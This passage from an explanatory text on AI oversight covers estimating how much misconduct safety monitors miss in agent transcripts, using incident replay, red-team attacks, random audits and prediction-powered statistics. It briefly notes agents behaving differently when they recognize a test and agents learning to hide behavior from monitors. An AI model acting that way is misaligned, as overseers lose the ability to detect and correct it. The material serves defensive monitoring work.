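An operator of a layered system should also audit each layer's rejected cases separately. In the two-monitor cascade described earlier, the second monitor cancels about 47,500 of the first one's alarms, including 90 real ones. Bad transcripts are about 18 times as common among these canceled alarms as among the transcripts the first monitor cleared. By labeling 5,000 of the canceled alarms, the operator would find about nine misses and could estimate the second monitor's total of 90 misses with a standard error of about 29.

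OpenAI evaluates its system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitors. Using several methods makes sense because each measures recall on a different set of cases.

### Incidents, simulated attacks and audits

Replaying recorded incidents tests a monitor on real misconduct. An operator can rerun the same incidents after every change to the monitor to check for a loss of recall. But known incidents overrepresent conspicuous misconduct, so catching them all is only mildly reassuring. OpenAI, for example, has reported that its monitor for internal coding agents flagged everything that employees had reported independently.

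An incident collection also contains only the kinds of failure that have already occurred. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. A monitor improved this way should do well on the failures that prompted the improvement, but its score on them can't show how well it would catch new kinds of failure.

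Simulated attacks solve the shortage of cases. With 1,000 of them, an operator can measure a recall of 90% to within about two percentage points. That margin covers only sampling error, and the choice of attacks can easily introduce a larger error. A red team that knows the monitor well may produce attacks that are much harder to detect than anything an agent would do unprompted, while attacks from a simple template may be much easier to detect.

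The agent producing the attack may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses test awareness as an issue for fixed evaluations, along with whether their results hold in other settings. If the operator plants finished transcripts in the review queue and reviewers can't tell which ones are planted, the same cases can also measure the reviewers' recall.

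A random audit is the only one of the three methods that samples natural misconduct without relying on someone to notice or invent it first. It therefore gives the best estimate of recall in deployment, despite its wide margins of error. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of simulated attacks. In one day of deployment it raises 900 true alarms, and an audit of a random 5% of the traffic it cleared finds 20 confirmed misses. This implies about 400 misses in total and a recall of 69%, with an interval from roughly 59% to 79%. The operator should trust the audit's estimate and conclude that the simulated attacks are too easy.

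The opposite disagreement is harder to interpret. If the monitor catches 60% of simulated attacks and the audit finds hardly any misses, natural misconduct may be easier to spot than the simulated attacks, or the checker may miss the same things as the monitor. To test the second explanation, the operator can give the checker the simulated attacks that the monitor missed. If the checker misses most of them too, the audit is only weak evidence that the monitor catches most natural misconduct.

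### Combining human and model labels

Language models can label far more transcripts than people can, but less reliably. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses a small random sample of human labels to correct a large number of model labels. Let h be the share of the sample that people judge to be misconduct, m_sample the share of the same sample that the model flags, and m_rest the share it flags among the remaining transcripts. The estimate is

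h + η × (m_rest − m_sample)

where η sets how much the estimate relies on the model. A value of 0 ignores the model entirely.

Suppose the operator wants to know the precision of the monitor's alarms. People label 1,000 random alarms and find 20 real cases, or 2.0%. A model flags 7.5% of those 1,000 alarms and 6.5% of the rest, so by chance the sample was a little more suspicious than average. Weighting this difference by η = 0.25 gives an estimate of 2.0% + 0.25 × (6.5% − 7.5%), or 1.75%.

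A bad model can't bias this estimate. In a random sample, the model flags the same share on average as it does elsewhere, so the correction averages to zero. Errors by the human labelers still bias it, because the method treats their labels as correct.

With the best choice of η and plenty of model labels, the method removes a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. When misconduct is rare, this share is roughly the model's recall times its precision. Precision falls with the base rate, so the model helps less when the base rate is low. The table shows what 10,000 human labels are worth when combined with labels from a model that has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate.

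| Transcripts | Base rate | Variance removed | Equivalent number of human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 50% | 82% | 54,000 |
| All traffic | 0.1% | 43% | 17,400 |
| Cleared traffic | 0.01% | 8% | 10,800 |

The model labels add almost nothing when used this way to count misses. Relying on them fully, with η = 1, would make the variance nearly ten times as large as with human labels alone. The operator can get a much better estimate by having people read everything the model flags and a random sample of the rest, then weighting the results. Prediction-powered estimates are more useful for the overall base rate and for more common kinds of misconduct.

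Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use the method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* to decide when a deployed model has become worse. They estimate the model's average error since deployment and raise an alarm when a lower bound on that average exceeds an upper bound on the error before deployment by more than a chosen tolerance. They found that this detected harmful changes sooner and more accurately than existing methods in tests on image classification, language models with another model as judge, and a telecommunications task.

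The bounds remain valid however often the operator checks them. An operator who ran an ordinary test at the 5% level on each day's data would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. Zhang, Cai and colleagues limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to a figure chosen in advance. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model's labels are. They can also adjust η daily, provided that each day's value depends only on earlier data.

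Two features of the method limit its use for measuring missed misconduct. The first is that its bounds are wide. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound they mention for the error before deployment, has a margin of 1.2 percentage points with 10,000 labels at 95% confidence. In the running example, missed misconduct makes up 0.01% of all traffic, so it could increase a hundredfold without exceeding that margin. The bounds they use for their own method adapt better to the data, but even those can't be tighter than the rule of three allows.

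The method also tracks an average over the whole period since deployment, which can hide a recent rise in the miss rate. If a monitor misses 10% of misconduct for 100 days and then 50% for the next 25, the average miss rate is only 18%. An operator should restart the calculation after each new version of the agent or the monitor, and perhaps every month, dividing the permitted chance of a false alarm among the restarts.

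### Updating the estimates

Once people have labeled random samples of both alarms and cleared traffic, the operator no longer needs the builder's error rates. Suppose a month of audits gives an average of 900 real alarms, 49,950 false alarms and 400 misses a day. The base rate is then 1,300 in a million, or 0.13%, recall is 69%, and the false positive rate is still 5%.

Putting the new base rate into the prior-correction formula would make the probabilities worse. Raising π from 0.1% to 0.13% multiplies the odds of every transcript by 1.3, so the predicted precision of the alarms would rise from 1.8% to 2.3%, but the precision measured from the labels is still 1.8%. All the additional misconduct is among the cleared transcripts, so misconduct no longer has the same distribution of scores as in the builder's test, and the label-shift assumption no longer holds. The operator should refit the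 calibration curve on the labeled traffic, weighting each transcript by the inverse of its chance of being selected for labeling.

Audits of the band just below the threshold also help the operator decide whether to lower the threshold. In the normal model, 0.1% of the transcripts in that band are bad, so flagging the whole band is worthwhile if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm. If the audit finds that 0.4% are bad, the ratio falls to 249. The operator can calculate this from the audit without knowing the base rate or assuming the normal model. But if most of the misses have low scores, lowering the threshold will hardly help, and the builder needs to train the monitor on those misses.

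When natural cases are still few, the operator may want to combine them with the builder's test instead of replacing it. The monitor caught 450 of the test's 500 bad transcripts. If the operator adds ten natural cases, of which the monitor caught six, estimated recall falls only from 90% to 89%, because each synthetic case gets as much weight as a natural one. An operator who considers the whole test worth only 20 natural cases would count it as 18 caught out of 20, making the combined estimate 24 out of 30, or 80%. The choice of 20 is a judgment, and trying other values would show how much the estimate depends on it.

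Old audit results become less useful too, because developers replace their agents and customers change what they ask for. An operator who averages over a long period has more misses to count but may be measuring how the monitor performed on an agent that is no longer in use. If the operator stores each labeled transcript with its score, its chance of selection and the versions of the agent and monitor, they can drop or down-weight outdated results later. They should also update the stored labels when complaints arrive late, like the one about the spreadsheet macro.

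Misses used to train the monitor can't also provide a fair test of it, so the builder should set aside a random part of each audit for testing before training on the rest. Training the agent on the misses is riskier because the agent may learn to hide the behavior. The next audit would then find fewer misses even if the agent had not improved.
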